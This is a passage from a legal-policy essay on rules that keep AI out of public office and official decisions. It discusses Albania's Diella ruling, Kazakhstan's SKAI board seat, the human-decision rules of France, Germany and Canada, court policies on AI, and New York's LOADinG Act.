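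The court then found no way to apply the principle to the decrees. It can review general legal rules, but it considered that these provisions affected only Rama as an individual and created no new powers or structures. It can settle disputes between branches of the state, but it held that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring one. It can also check whether a constitutional official is eligible for office, but it did not consider Diella such an official, regardless of what the decrees called it.

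The court gave its full reasoning on November 9. It wrote that the virtual minister is a program, not a natural person with legal capacity, so the rules on eligibility and incompatible posts do not apply to it. The court also found that the virtual minister is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. It described Diella as an instrument for processing data in procurement and tender procedures, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

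The majority's decision partly achieves what a rule barring AI from office is meant to achieve. If Diella is not a minister, it has no ministerial powers, and an order issued on its sole authority should bind nobody. Rama remains answerable. Oddly, though, the eligibility rules, which exist to keep out those who cannot hold an office, did not apply to Diella because it was so far from eligible that the judges did not treat it as an office-holder at all. The decrees stand, and the government can go on calling its software a minister.

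The American personhood bans could lead to the same result. Their central provision, that AI is not a person, is close to the Albanian judges' premise for concluding that the eligibility rules did not apply. A legislature that wants to prevent another Diella should therefore forbid officials to confer the title on software, as well as barring software from holding the post. It should also give a court express power to annul any attempt to confer the title.

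Calling Diella a tool also leaves open how much it influences contracts. "Processing data" could mean sorting paperwork or scoring bids so that the highest score wins. Suppose a ministry receives four bids to resurface a road. The software scores them, and an official signs a contract with the top-scoring bidder, as she did for the previous 50 tenders. On the court's reasoning, the official awarded the contract with the help of an instrument. A losing bidder could cite the court's principle against the state and argue that a tool had in practice replaced a public power. He might win, but he would first have to prove how the official used the score, and none of the court's three grounds required the judges to examine this.

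The people who build such a tool can influence a decision as much as the official who signs it. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. The investigations do not prove guilt or show that anyone tampered with a tender. But a rule about who may be a minister does not cover whoever sets the criteria for scoring bids, and that person can favour one bidder without holding any office.

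### Kazakhstan's AI director

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, manages the country's national companies. The government is its only shareholder and elects its board, which the prime minister chairs. An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board on September 26, 2025, the day after an aide to the president left it.

SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the Fund's portfolio companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) called it a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". Fergana, a news agency covering Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was just a publicity stunt.

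At its first meeting, on October 17, SKAI presented figures showing that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The same passage compares 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025 to 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024. The 2024 contract figure looks like an error, since it is lower than the number of producers, and Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) repeats it. The error could have come from SKAI, its data or a press officer. If a human director had presented a wrong figure, the other directors could have asked her for its source.

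SKAI votes on strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*. Under the Fund's statute, the board decides on bond issues and other borrowing worth 1% or more of the Fund's equity, and on buying or selling stakes of 10% or more in other companies. In 2025 the board considered 79 matters, including the 2026 budget and deals with related parties, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*.

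The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote can change the result only when the humans are closely divided. When SKAI joined, the board had six human members, whom Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors* lists. A seventh human joined on December 20, 2025, left in March 2026, and had a successor by late April. The table covers only votes in which every member takes part and nobody abstains.

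| How the humans vote | Result without SKAI | SKAI votes for | SKAI votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six humans: 4 for, 2 against | Passes | Passes 5–2 | Passes 4–3 |
| Six humans: 3 for, 3 against | Fails | **Passes 4–3** | Fails 3–4 |
| Seven humans: 4 for, 3 against | Passes | Passes 5–3 | **Fails 4–4** |
| Seven humans: 3 for, 4 against | Fails | Fails 4–4 | Fails 3–5 |

With six humans on the board, SKAI's vote can pass a proposal on which they split 3–3, but it cannot defeat one that most of them support. With seven, SKAI can defeat a proposal that the humans support 4–3 by creating a 4–4 tie, but it cannot pass one that most of them oppose. Adding a seventh human therefore turned SKAI's tie-breaking vote into a possible veto, though people may not have noticed this at the time. If the chairman has a casting vote, the prime minister, as chairman, decides a 4–4 tie.

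Boards chaired by a prime minister probably rarely split evenly, so SKAI is likely to have more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors before they vote, which can affect every item on the agenda.

#### Whether the seat is lawful

The natural-person requirement appears to rule SKAI out. When an association of minority shareholders raised the issue, the Fund pointed to its own statute, under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Unicase rightly finds this reply weak. The provision covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible, and the Fund's statute applies ordinary company law wherever it has no rule of its own. If the power to elect members overrode the requirement, the government could also put a company on the board.

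Absentee voting raises another difficulty. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 this way, with directors sending in ballots. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, so a member of staff presumably has to do it. Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, and a court could regard the staff member's signature as delegation. The court might also exclude SKAI when checking whether enough directors cast ballots to make the decision valid.

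If a court found the appointment void, most of the board's decisions ought to survive, because they would have passed without SKAI. The exceptions would be decisions where its vote changed the result or completed the quorum. Someone would have to search the minutes to find them, and until then lenders and business partners could not be sure which deals were safe. Unicase advises investors to ask for written assurances that they will be compensated if a court invalidates a decision on procedural grounds. An office rule should avoid this uncertainty by specifying that a decision stands if it would have passed without the AI's vote.

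#### Who answers for SKAI's vote

Nobody can sue SKAI or make it pay damages. In principle the human directors remain responsible for the board's decisions, but if SKAI breaks a tie, three of them will have voted against the result. The staff who configured the system or signed its ballot never sat on the board. The government could answer for having chosen SKAI, much as Rama answers for Diella, but that is very different from answering for a particular bond issue.

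The ordinary duties of a director also fit SKAI badly. Members must declare conflicts of interest and must not vote where they have one, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. SKAI runs on Kazakhtelecom's hardware, so it is unclear whether it should vote on Kazakhtelecom's affairs, or who would tell it to abstain. Its independence from management is also doubtful. The board supervises the Fund's managers, but the Fund introduced SKAI and supplied it with documents. A manager could, in principle, change SKAI's instructions to make it more agreeable.

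SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The Fund attributes directors' absences to "objective reasons". By 2026 SKAI's status was less clear. The Fund had told the stock exchange, KASE, in September 2025 that SKAI was an independent director, but its later sustainability report counts only four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI only as a member. In an appendix to the annual report, Samruk-Kazyna describes SKAI as both a digital board member and "a new tool" for corporate governance. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) reported a board of "eight people", a total that is correct only if SKAI is counted.

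The Fund is also developing SKAI into an AI system for its whole group of companies, including a central data platform, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. If managers use the same system to prepare proposals that SKAI then votes on as a director, the board will be less independent, even if every human director is diligent.

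### Are personhood bans premature?

Critics of the American statutes think legislators should leave the question open. AI Frontiers reports an argument by the researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. If an AI agent causes harm on its own initiative, it may be hard to prove that any human was negligent. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing these resources might deter it. The agent would not have to be conscious, just as corporations pay fines without being conscious.

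Some of the newer bills also declare that AI cannot be conscious, a scientific question that a vote cannot settle. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. None of the laws and bills he examined would expire or require review as the science develops. He suggests that Oklahoma could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then required legislators to vote on it again.

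Supporters reply that companies must not be able to blame their software. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill spoke of firms shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Ohio's bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm. AI Frontiers accepts that personhood also carries risks. A powerful system could use property rights to accumulate wealth and influence, and if AI systems could vote, one company could create huge numbers of voters by copying them.

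Both sides make reasonable points about property and liability, but very little of their dispute concerns public office. A legislature could let AI agents hold assets and pay damages while still requiring every minister and director of a state company to be human. A rule about public office need not mention consciousness. The critics come closest to arguing for AI in government when AI Frontiers suggests that voting in a democracy might align AI agents with human civic norms. That is speculative, and the problem of copied voters seems a good reason not to try it first in a real election.

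One argument for barring AI from public office is that punishing software is pointless. Future systems might respond to penalties, which weakens that argument. But dismissing an official is also meant to put someone different in charge, and a government that dismissed an AI minister could immediately install an identical copy under another name.

Rost's idea of an expiry date suits a personhood ban better than an office rule. Judges and legislators would still have to decide what rights to grant after a personhood ban lapsed, whereas a government that already wanted an AI minister could appoint one the same day an office rule lapsed. Legislators could avoid that risk and still allow for new evidence by reviewing the office rule regularly and keeping it in force until they vote to change it.

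### A human who only relays the AI's decisions

Breaches of a rule barring AI from office are unusually easy to detect, because an inspector can check the list of ministers or directors for one that is not human. Albania's president signed public decrees, and Samruk-Kazyna notified the stock exchange. Governments that make these appointments tend to want publicity, so secret appointments are unlikely to be a serious problem.

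Suppose Samruk-Kazyna replaces SKAI with an elected human director to comply with the natural-person requirement. Before each meeting, SKAI sends her a recommendation, and she always votes for it. This satisfies the office rule, but the board makes exactly the same decisions as it would have with SKAI in the seat, including any decided by a single vote.

The change has some value because the new director can be questioned, sued or dismissed, and she might refuse a recommendation that would ruin the Fund. But the public can no longer tell from the list of directors that software is deciding how one of them votes.

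British company law already addresses people who direct a board without sitting on it. It defines a "shadow director" as a person whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow, and places some directors' duties on that person. The definition requires a person, so it would not apply to SKAI. It also excludes professional advice, because someone can follow advice regularly and still exercise their own judgment. A finance minister, for example, may accept her department's forecasts every year because she has read them carefully and found them sound.

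Voting records can help distinguish a careful director from one who only relays SKAI's recommendations, but they need to be long. Suppose a careful director would agree with 95% of the recommendations, with each decision independent of the others. She would still have about a 36% chance of agreeing with 20 in a row, so a perfect record over 20 votes would be weak evidence that she only relays them. The chance falls to about 2% over the 79 matters the board considered in 2025. A year of perfect agreement would be good grounds for asking what she reads before she votes, though it could also mean that SKAI's advice was good enough for a careful director to agree with more than 95% of it.

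To catch the most open cases, the rule could forbid office-holders to bind themselves in advance to an AI's output, whether by contract, party rule or campaign promise, and treat any such commitment as void. Kazakhstan's ban on directors delegating their functions is a useful model. The rule would not catch a director who has made no commitment but agrees with the AI because it is easier.

A legislature must also decide whether AI may attend meetings without a vote. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi investment group, created a board observer seat for an AI system called Aiden Insight, which follows discussions live and offers analysis and recommendations. An office rule that covered only posts and votes would let SKAI move to a similar seat. It would lose the power to break a tie, but it could still advise the directors on every item they vote on.

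## Requiring a human decision in agencies and courts

If SKAI became an observer instead of a board member, an office rule would no longer apply to it. A decision rule still could, because it names a class of decisions and requires a person to make them, whatever position the AI holds. If no person made the decision, a court can usually annul it and send the matter back to the authority. A benefits office that stopped a disability allowance without the required human decision would then have to resume the payments and have an officer decide the case again, though the officer might reach the same result.

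Courts can annul a decision only if someone sues. A claimant who receives an ordinary refusal letter has no reason to suspect that software made the decision, so a rule requiring a human decision also needs a duty to tell people when software took part.

The hardest part of writing such a rule is choosing which decisions it covers. A law that reserved every official decision for people would forbid automatic tax refunds. In Germany it might also forbid traffic lights, because legal scholars there treat them as automated administrative orders (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). France, Germany and Canada have each made this choice differently.

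### France: software the authority can control and explain

French law used to forbid public bodies from using software alone to make decisions about a person, as Lanna explains in *France* (2026). In 2018 parliament used the GDPR's exception for national laws to permit this for a wide range of administrative decisions. Opponents took the new law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down statutes before they come into force. They argued that an agency relying entirely on an algorithm gives up its power to assess individual situations. They considered self-learning software even worse, because if the software rewrote its rules, the agency could not know which rules it had applied.

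The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld the law in its decision 2018-765 DC. It held that an algorithm may assess a person's situation alone if it applies rules and criteria that the authority defined in advance. The ruling also relied on several safeguards:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot do so without harming a protected interest such as public security, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
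- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not rely on the algorithm alone when it rules on the appeal.
- The software may not process sensitive data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions and trade union membership.
- The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated his case. Software that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

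The bar on self-revising software does not cover a model that a contractor trained on past claims and then froze, because the model does not change while in use. It probably also doesn't cover a model that the office retrains every quarter, if the office validates each new version before switching to it.

The duty to explain is harder to meet. An official who uses a logistic regression can list the factors that counted against a claimant and the weight of each. If she uses a large language model, she can show the claimant the instructions and documents it received, but she cannot trace in detail how they led to a refusal. The model could write an explanation, but nobody could be sure that the explanation described what determined the result.

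The warehouse worker with the bad back has a claim that depends on medical records, so the ban on sensitive data would prevent a French office from letting software alone refuse it, however simple the software was. The same office could automate a housing benefit that depends only on rent and income.

France has also dealt with trade secrets, which kept OQ from learning how SCHUFA had scored her. Ferrari Zumbini's comparison of eleven legal systems, *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (2026), reports that the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, does not let agencies invoke trade secrets when an algorithm affects someone's legal position. The problem arises less often in France because, according to Lanna, French administrations design most of their algorithms themselves, including those for family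 allowances and unemployment benefits. They buy algorithms mainly for policing and security.

An amendment reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2021) proposed to void any algorithm-based decision that failed to mention the algorithm. The data-protection act voids only fully automated decisions for that omission. If a clerk approves each result, the office must still mention the algorithm, but its decisions are not automatically void if it fails to do so.

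### Germany: no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which parliament added in 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts meet the legal conditions. Officials have discretion if a statute provides that they "may" revoke a licence after a violation, but not if it provides that they "must". A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether the facts meet the conditions. Examiners have it when they judge whether an essay deserves to pass, and courts review their judgment only lightly.

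An agency cannot automate on its own initiative, because it needs a provision that permits it. Lawmakers have permitted little so far. Public broadcasters may automate their fee notices under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), which repeats the condition about discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give vehicle registration as the other main example.

A benefits office would mostly follow a different law, because Germany has separate procedural codes for taxes and social benefits. Both permit full automation unless something about the individual case calls for an official. A tax return leaves the automatic procedure if a risk-management program flags it, staff select it for a random check, or the taxpayer requests this in a special section of the form. The last option is an unusually good safeguard because the taxpayer can involve a human before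 the decision by writing a sentence, instead of having to appeal afterward. The social code requires officials to consider relevant facts that the automatic procedure would miss, but it does not specify how a claimant should report them.

Bavaria has dropped the discretion test. Its Digital Act of 2022 instead requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to offer non-digital advice and hearings.

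An automated decision breaches section 35a if no law permits the automation. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars mostly consider such a decision unlawful but not void, so it stands until someone challenges it. They also class the section as procedural, so a court may disregard a breach that made no difference to the outcome. This makes some sense, because when the law allows only one result and the software found it, sending the file back to an officer would change nothing. If software exercised discretion, however, the flaw is substantive and the decision may be void from the start.

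The bigger weakness is that section 35a covers only full automation. German law puts few limits on software that recommends decisions, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may rubber-stamp its proposals instead of using their discretion.

### Canada: the size of the harm

Canada's rule depends on how much damage a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts each system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects, while level IV decisions often have irreversible, permanent ones. At levels I and II, software may decide alone. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process and a person must make the final decision. The head of the department must also approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve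 a level IV system.

A department sets the level itself by filling in a questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A department that wants full automation therefore has a reason to score low. It could argue that stopping a disability allowance belongs at level II because a successful appeal restores the money, but a claimant who lost his flat while waiting for the appeal would put it at level III. The department has to publish the result, so outsiders can at least dispute it.

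Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers even systems that only summarise a client's file for the officer who decides. It does not cover systems that merely calculate or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. The guide does include rules that people devised using their own judgment, so the directive would probably have covered Robodebt's income averaging, which relied on an assumption that officials had chosen as well as on calculation.

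It does not cover some large institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces. A department can also ask a review board for an exception to a requirement.

The directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute. The Treasury Board can penalize violations with whatever measures it considers appropriate under the law on public finances, but the directive gives claimants no right to have a decision annulled. The government amended it in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable and to strengthen the testing of systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

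| | France | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| When software may decide alone | The authority controls and can explain it, and it uses no sensitive data | A legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion (looser tests for tax and benefits) | The department has scored the system at level I or II |
| Could software alone stop the worker's allowance? | No, because it would use health data | Only if nothing in his case calls for an official | Depends on the score |
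| Who checks | The authority on appeal, then the courts | The courts | The department, its head or the Treasury Board |
| Effect of a breach | Annulment, and nullity if a fully automated decision lacks the notice | Usually unlawful but valid until challenged, possibly void if software exercised discretion | Internal measures |

A clerk who approves an algorithm's flag in ten seconds weakens the rules in Germany, France and Canada. In Germany, her click makes the decision partly automated, so the limits on full automation do not apply. In France, the office can argue that the algorithm was not the sole basis for the decision. In Canada, she has made the final decision, but the department must also show that people intervened at specific points in the process. In Germany and France, a claimant could cite the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the flag determined the result.

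Austria and Italy focus more on who is responsible for the decision. Austria's general procedure law requires an authorised person to approve a written decision and be named in it. Its Constitutional Court therefore accepts automated decisions only under a specific law that makes an authority accountable for them. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their work, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. A claimant can identify who is responsible under both rules, but neither ensures that the named official has read the file.

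### Why discretion is the usual dividing line

Other jurisdictions, like Germany, use discretion to determine which decisions may be automated. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the Spanish region of Aragon prohibits automating decisions that require subjective criteria. Even Canada uses a version of this test, since its directive doesn't cover systems that involve no judgment.

Part of the reason is that courts can much more easily correct decisions that involve no discretion. If a statute sets a fee, a judge can work out the right amount and compare it with what was charged. When the statute leaves a choice, judges mostly check whether the official stayed within legal limits, so the quality of the result depends heavily on whoever made the original decision. Discretion also lets officials respond to circumstances that legislators did not foresee, and parliament gave it to officials who are accountable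 for their choices.

The other part was technical. The software that German authorities use for decisions is still mostly deterministic, meaning it follows fixed steps and always gives the same output for the same input. Such a program can calculate a fee in a way anyone can trace, but it cannot weigh a family's hardship against the public interest in recovering money.

Newer AI can handle decisions that involve discretion. Suppose a benefits office mistakenly overpaid a claimant by €2,400, and under the law it "may" waive repayment in cases of hardship. She sends a two-page letter about rent arrears and a sick child. When section 35a passed, the office's software could not have done anything useful with such a letter. A language model in late 2026 can read it, check it against her bank statements, compare it with earlier waivers and write a reasoned decision. It may well do this more carefully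 than an officer with four minutes per case.

The technical reason for the line has largely gone, at least for cases like this one, and the argument about unforeseen circumstances is now weaker, but the argument about who chooses still holds. There is no single right answer to how much hardship justifies giving up €2,400 of public money, and whoever answers that question for every claimant is making policy. A hundred officers will answer it differently, and their managers, the courts and the press can argue about the differences. Using a model would probably make decisions more consistent, which is fairer in one way, but it may weigh hardship against public money in a way that no official ever adopted. If the supplier updates the model and the share of waivers falls from 40% to 25%, the policy has changed without anyone having decided on it.

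Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" to address that problem in American law. An agency would have to go through a new procedure whenever updating its AI amounted to amending the rule the system applies. The trigger resembles the French requirement that the authority validate changes, but it would also open those changes to outsiders.

Caputo argues that AI could make official reasoning easier to check. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. This is the best answer to the worry that nobody can review machine discretion. An auditor can run the claimant's letter through the model again without the sick child and see whether the decision changes, which she cannot do with an officer. But the test only shows how hardship affects the model's decision, and someone still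 has to judge whether it should affect the office's decisions that way. The argument therefore supports letting AI recommend decisions in discretionary cases more than letting AI make them.

Whether a decision involves discretion is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Whether someone owes a debt is not a matter of discretion, so a ban limited to discretionary decisions would not have stopped Robodebt. Some decisions that involve no discretion in the legal sense are still very hard. German courts fully review whether there is a "prevailing public interest", so the term leaves officials no discretion, but applying it takes a good deal of judgment. Deciding whether a man's back injury leaves him unable to work is difficult in much the same way. Some scholars would read section 35a as also excluding terms like "prevailing public interest", but according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer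 the legislative history does not support this reading.

A legislature could combine the German and Canadian tests. A person would have to make any decision where the law leaves a real choice, or where a mistake would do serious harm that is difficult to undo. Software could still set fees and grant routine applications. The legislature should also state in the law that discretion is reserved for people so that a person is responsible for the decision. A rule based on what software cannot do could be challenged each time the software improves.

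### What courts reserve for judges

Judges mostly do work that section 35a bars software from doing, such as weighing evidence, applying vague terms and choosing a sentence. Court rules therefore tend to specify which tasks within a case software may do, rather than which types of case it may decide. One exception is the automated procedure that German civil courts use for payment orders. A creditor claims a debt, and a judge considers the merits only if the debtor stops the order by objecting.

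The Kerala High Court's July 2025 policy, from southern India, is the strictest of five prominent court rules on AI. It applies to the district courts below the High Court and forbids judges and staff to use AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited tasks such as translation, but a translator or judge must verify the result. Courts must record each use, including the tool and how a person checked its output. Breaching the policy can lead to disciplinary action.

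Like Kerala, China's Supreme People's Court reserves the judgment for the judge. Its December 2022 opinion says that AI may not replace the judge however far the technology advances, that AI output serves only as a reference, and that the judge is responsible for the decision. But the opinion encourages far more use of AI to support judges than Kerala does, including legal research, help with drafting and warnings that a decision departs from those in similar cases. Judges may decline to use these tools. Still, a judge who knows that her court's managers may see such a warning has a reason to conform to the decisions in similar cases, even if she writes the whole judgment herself.

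In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that AI may support judges but may not substitute for them in assessing evidence or giving reasons, and that judges must disclose their use of it and check its answers. The case concerned a judge in Cartagena who ruled in January 2023 that an autistic child's insurer had to cover treatment without charging certain fees, and who included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. The Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached the decision on legal grounds and ChatGPT had not replaced that reasoning. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines.

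The order of events mattered a great deal, but the court had little besides the judge's own account to establish it. The judgment could have contained the same words if the judge had asked ChatGPT first and then found legal grounds for its answer.

The EU AI Act does not ban AI judging outright. The statement that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity" appears in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. The binding part of the Act classifies AI as high-risk if it helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, lists the administration of justice as a high-risk area alongside policing, migration and essential public services. High-risk systems need documentation, logs and human oversight, but tools for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published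 judgments, do not. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and, for some systems, August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the courts.

Even then, the Act's high-risk duties may not apply to an ordinary chatbot used by a clerk. They cover systems whose intended purpose is to assist a judicial authority, and the supplier of a general chatbot can say that it did not intend that use. A court that adopted the chatbot for judicial research would probably have given it a new purpose and taken on the supplier's duties. It is much less clear that a clerk does this merely by using it.

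California regulates courts' use of generative AI but does not reserve judgments for people. Under rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, each court must either ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it. The policy must forbid staff to enter confidential information into public AI systems. It must also require them to take reasonable steps to check accuracy and remove biased content, and to disclose when a work they give the public consists entirely of AI output. The rule does not cover judges' use of AI in deciding cases, which is addressed in a separate advisory standard.

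| | Banned | Allowed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala, 2025 | AI for any finding, relief, order or judgment | Approved tools for limited tasks | Judges and translators verify, and courts record each use |
| China, 2022 | AI replacing the judge | Research, drafting help, warnings about unusual decisions | The judge and the court system |
| Colombia, 2024 | AI replacing the judge's reasoning | Support that the judge discloses and verifies | The judge, then higher courts |
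| EU AI Act | No outright ban, but final decisions should stay human-driven | High-risk tools with safeguards, and administrative tools | National regulators, who may not interfere with judicial work |
| California, 2025 | Public AI tools for confidential data | Most other uses, under each court's policy | The user and each court |

In most of these systems, judges are the main check on their own use of AI. Judicial independence is a good reason to keep ministers and regulators away from a judge's reasoning, but it leaves appeals as the main outside check, and an appeal court reviews the judgment without seeing how the judge reached it.

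### How two faulty orders came to light

Such a breach can come to light when lawyers find errors in an order, as happened with the two American orders that judges withdrew in 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. A defence lawyer then wrote to the court that the order contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers noticed that the order named parties who were not in the case and attributed to the law words it did not contain.

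Both judges withdrew their orders in July, but neither publicly mentioned AI at the time. They disclosed its use in October, in letters answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, against his chambers' rules. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

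Opposing lawyers found the errors, but the use of AI came to light only after a senator asked about it. One of the two cases happened despite a ban in chambers, and the ban did not help uncover it. If the intern's draft had been accurate, neither the lawyer nor the senator would have had anything to question.

Known cases are therefore a poor measure of how often courts use AI. Suppose that one AI-drafted order in 20 contains a glaring error and that lawyers report half of those. Two reported orders would then suggest about 80 AI-drafted ones. If better models cut the error rate to one in 500, the same 80 orders would lead to fewer than 0.1 reports on average. Reported breaches could nearly disappear even if courts used AI just as much or far more.

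Agencies are less able than courts to catch errors made by AI. A lawsuit usually has lawyers on each side whose clients pay them to check every quotation. The warehouse worker has only a letter telling him that his allowance will stop on Friday, and he may not know which facts the office got wrong. AI use that causes no errors is harder still to detect, because an inspector would need evidence of how the decision was made, such as Kerala's record of each use or an audit log.

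Rules differ on whether a judge may adopt an accurate AI draft. Suppose a judge reads the whole file, studies the draft, agrees with it and signs. In Kerala that is a breach if the AI supplied the findings. China's opinion would probably allow it, since the judge decided and takes responsibility. In Colombia it would depend on whether the judge disclosed the draft and reasoned independently. A legislature that writes a decision rule for courts has to choose between these answers, because a requirement that "a judge must decide" is compatible with all of them.

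## Barring the transfer of public jobs to AI in local government and schools

A duties rule protects work that public employees already do, regardless of who decided a particular case. To check compliance, an inspector compares how the office worked before and after it adopted the software. If clerks used to read claimants' files and a model now evaluates them, work has passed to the AI, even if a clerk still presses "approve". If the clerks still read the files, the office complies, regardless of the quality of their decisions.

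*Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that California has adopted the country's first ban on AI-only firing decisions. Under this decision rule, a human manager could still choose to dismiss a whole records department and give its work to AI, which a duties rule would forbid.

The main American rule against transferring public employees' duties to AI is New York's LOADinG Act. Its original requirement for human review never took effect, but its job protections did.

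### How New York's law changed

Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steven Otis introduced the bill in June 2023 to regulate agencies' software. It had no employment provisions until June 3, 2024, three days before it passed, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. It required meaningful human review, as well as an assessment of each automated system's accuracy, bias and risks at least every two years. It also forbade agencies to use such systems to displace employees, or to transfer to software either employees' existing duties or "future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". All of these provisions had a one-year delay.

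New York governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders to change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. The first chapter amendment to this law, in February 2025, repealed the requirements for human review and impact assessments and dropped the ban on transferring future duties. It kept the other two job bans but moved them into the Civil Service Law, the state's main statute on public employment. They took effect on July 1, 2025, as Byte Back reported.

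In December 2025 Hochul signed New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7599-C* (2025), which brought back the assessments and extended them to public bodies across the state, again with a year's delay. The bill restored human review only in part. It called for an assessment of any tool "permitted under section five hundred two" with human review, but section 502 only required agencies to publish a list of their tools.

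The expansion also brought schools and universities under the job bans, with what looks like a drafting mistake. The new provisions for school districts forbade transferring duties performed by employees "of the state or any agency or public authority thereof", which does not obviously include teachers employed by a school district. A second chapter amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, corrected this in February 2026. It also repealed the assessments and human review again, ten months before they would have applied.

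Even the law's supporters have misstated what it requires. In June 2025 the state teachers' union, NYSUT (2025), told legislators that February's amendment had required human review, when the amendment had in fact repealed that requirement. After the 2026 amendment James Davis, president of the union for staff at the City University of New York (CUNY), said the university would have to report publicly on its uses of AI, according to Paul, in *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*. But the law requires CUNY to list only software used for employment decisions, such as hiring and discipline, and only "to the extent feasible".

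The Manhattan Institute concedes that the negotiations left too little on the public record to explain why job protection survived and human review did not. Gonzalez blames Hochul, who she says watered down the transparency provisions (Zou 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*).

The bans now cover state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages, school districts, community colleges and the two public university systems. Until they expire on July 1, 2028, the use of an AI system may not:

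- cost employees their jobs or positions, or reduce their non-overtime hours, wages or benefits;
- transfer duties that employees currently perform to the AI;
- impair union contracts, or change employees' civil service status or membership of a bargaining unit.

### Which software the job bans cover

The bans use the definition of AI in the state's AI inventory. Under the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, software counts only if it may "directly impact the public". It must control, materially affect or meaningfully influence outcomes for people's safety, welfare or rights, as in decisions about benefits, housing or education. The definition includes machine learning and language models but excludes basic calculations, "basic automation" and systems that follow pre-written if-then rules. The December 2025 expansion also applied the bans to automated decision-making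 tools, a much broader class, but the February 2026 amendment deleted that provision.

This definition works badly for a duties rule, because a clerk loses as much when her work goes to a simple script as when it goes to a language model.

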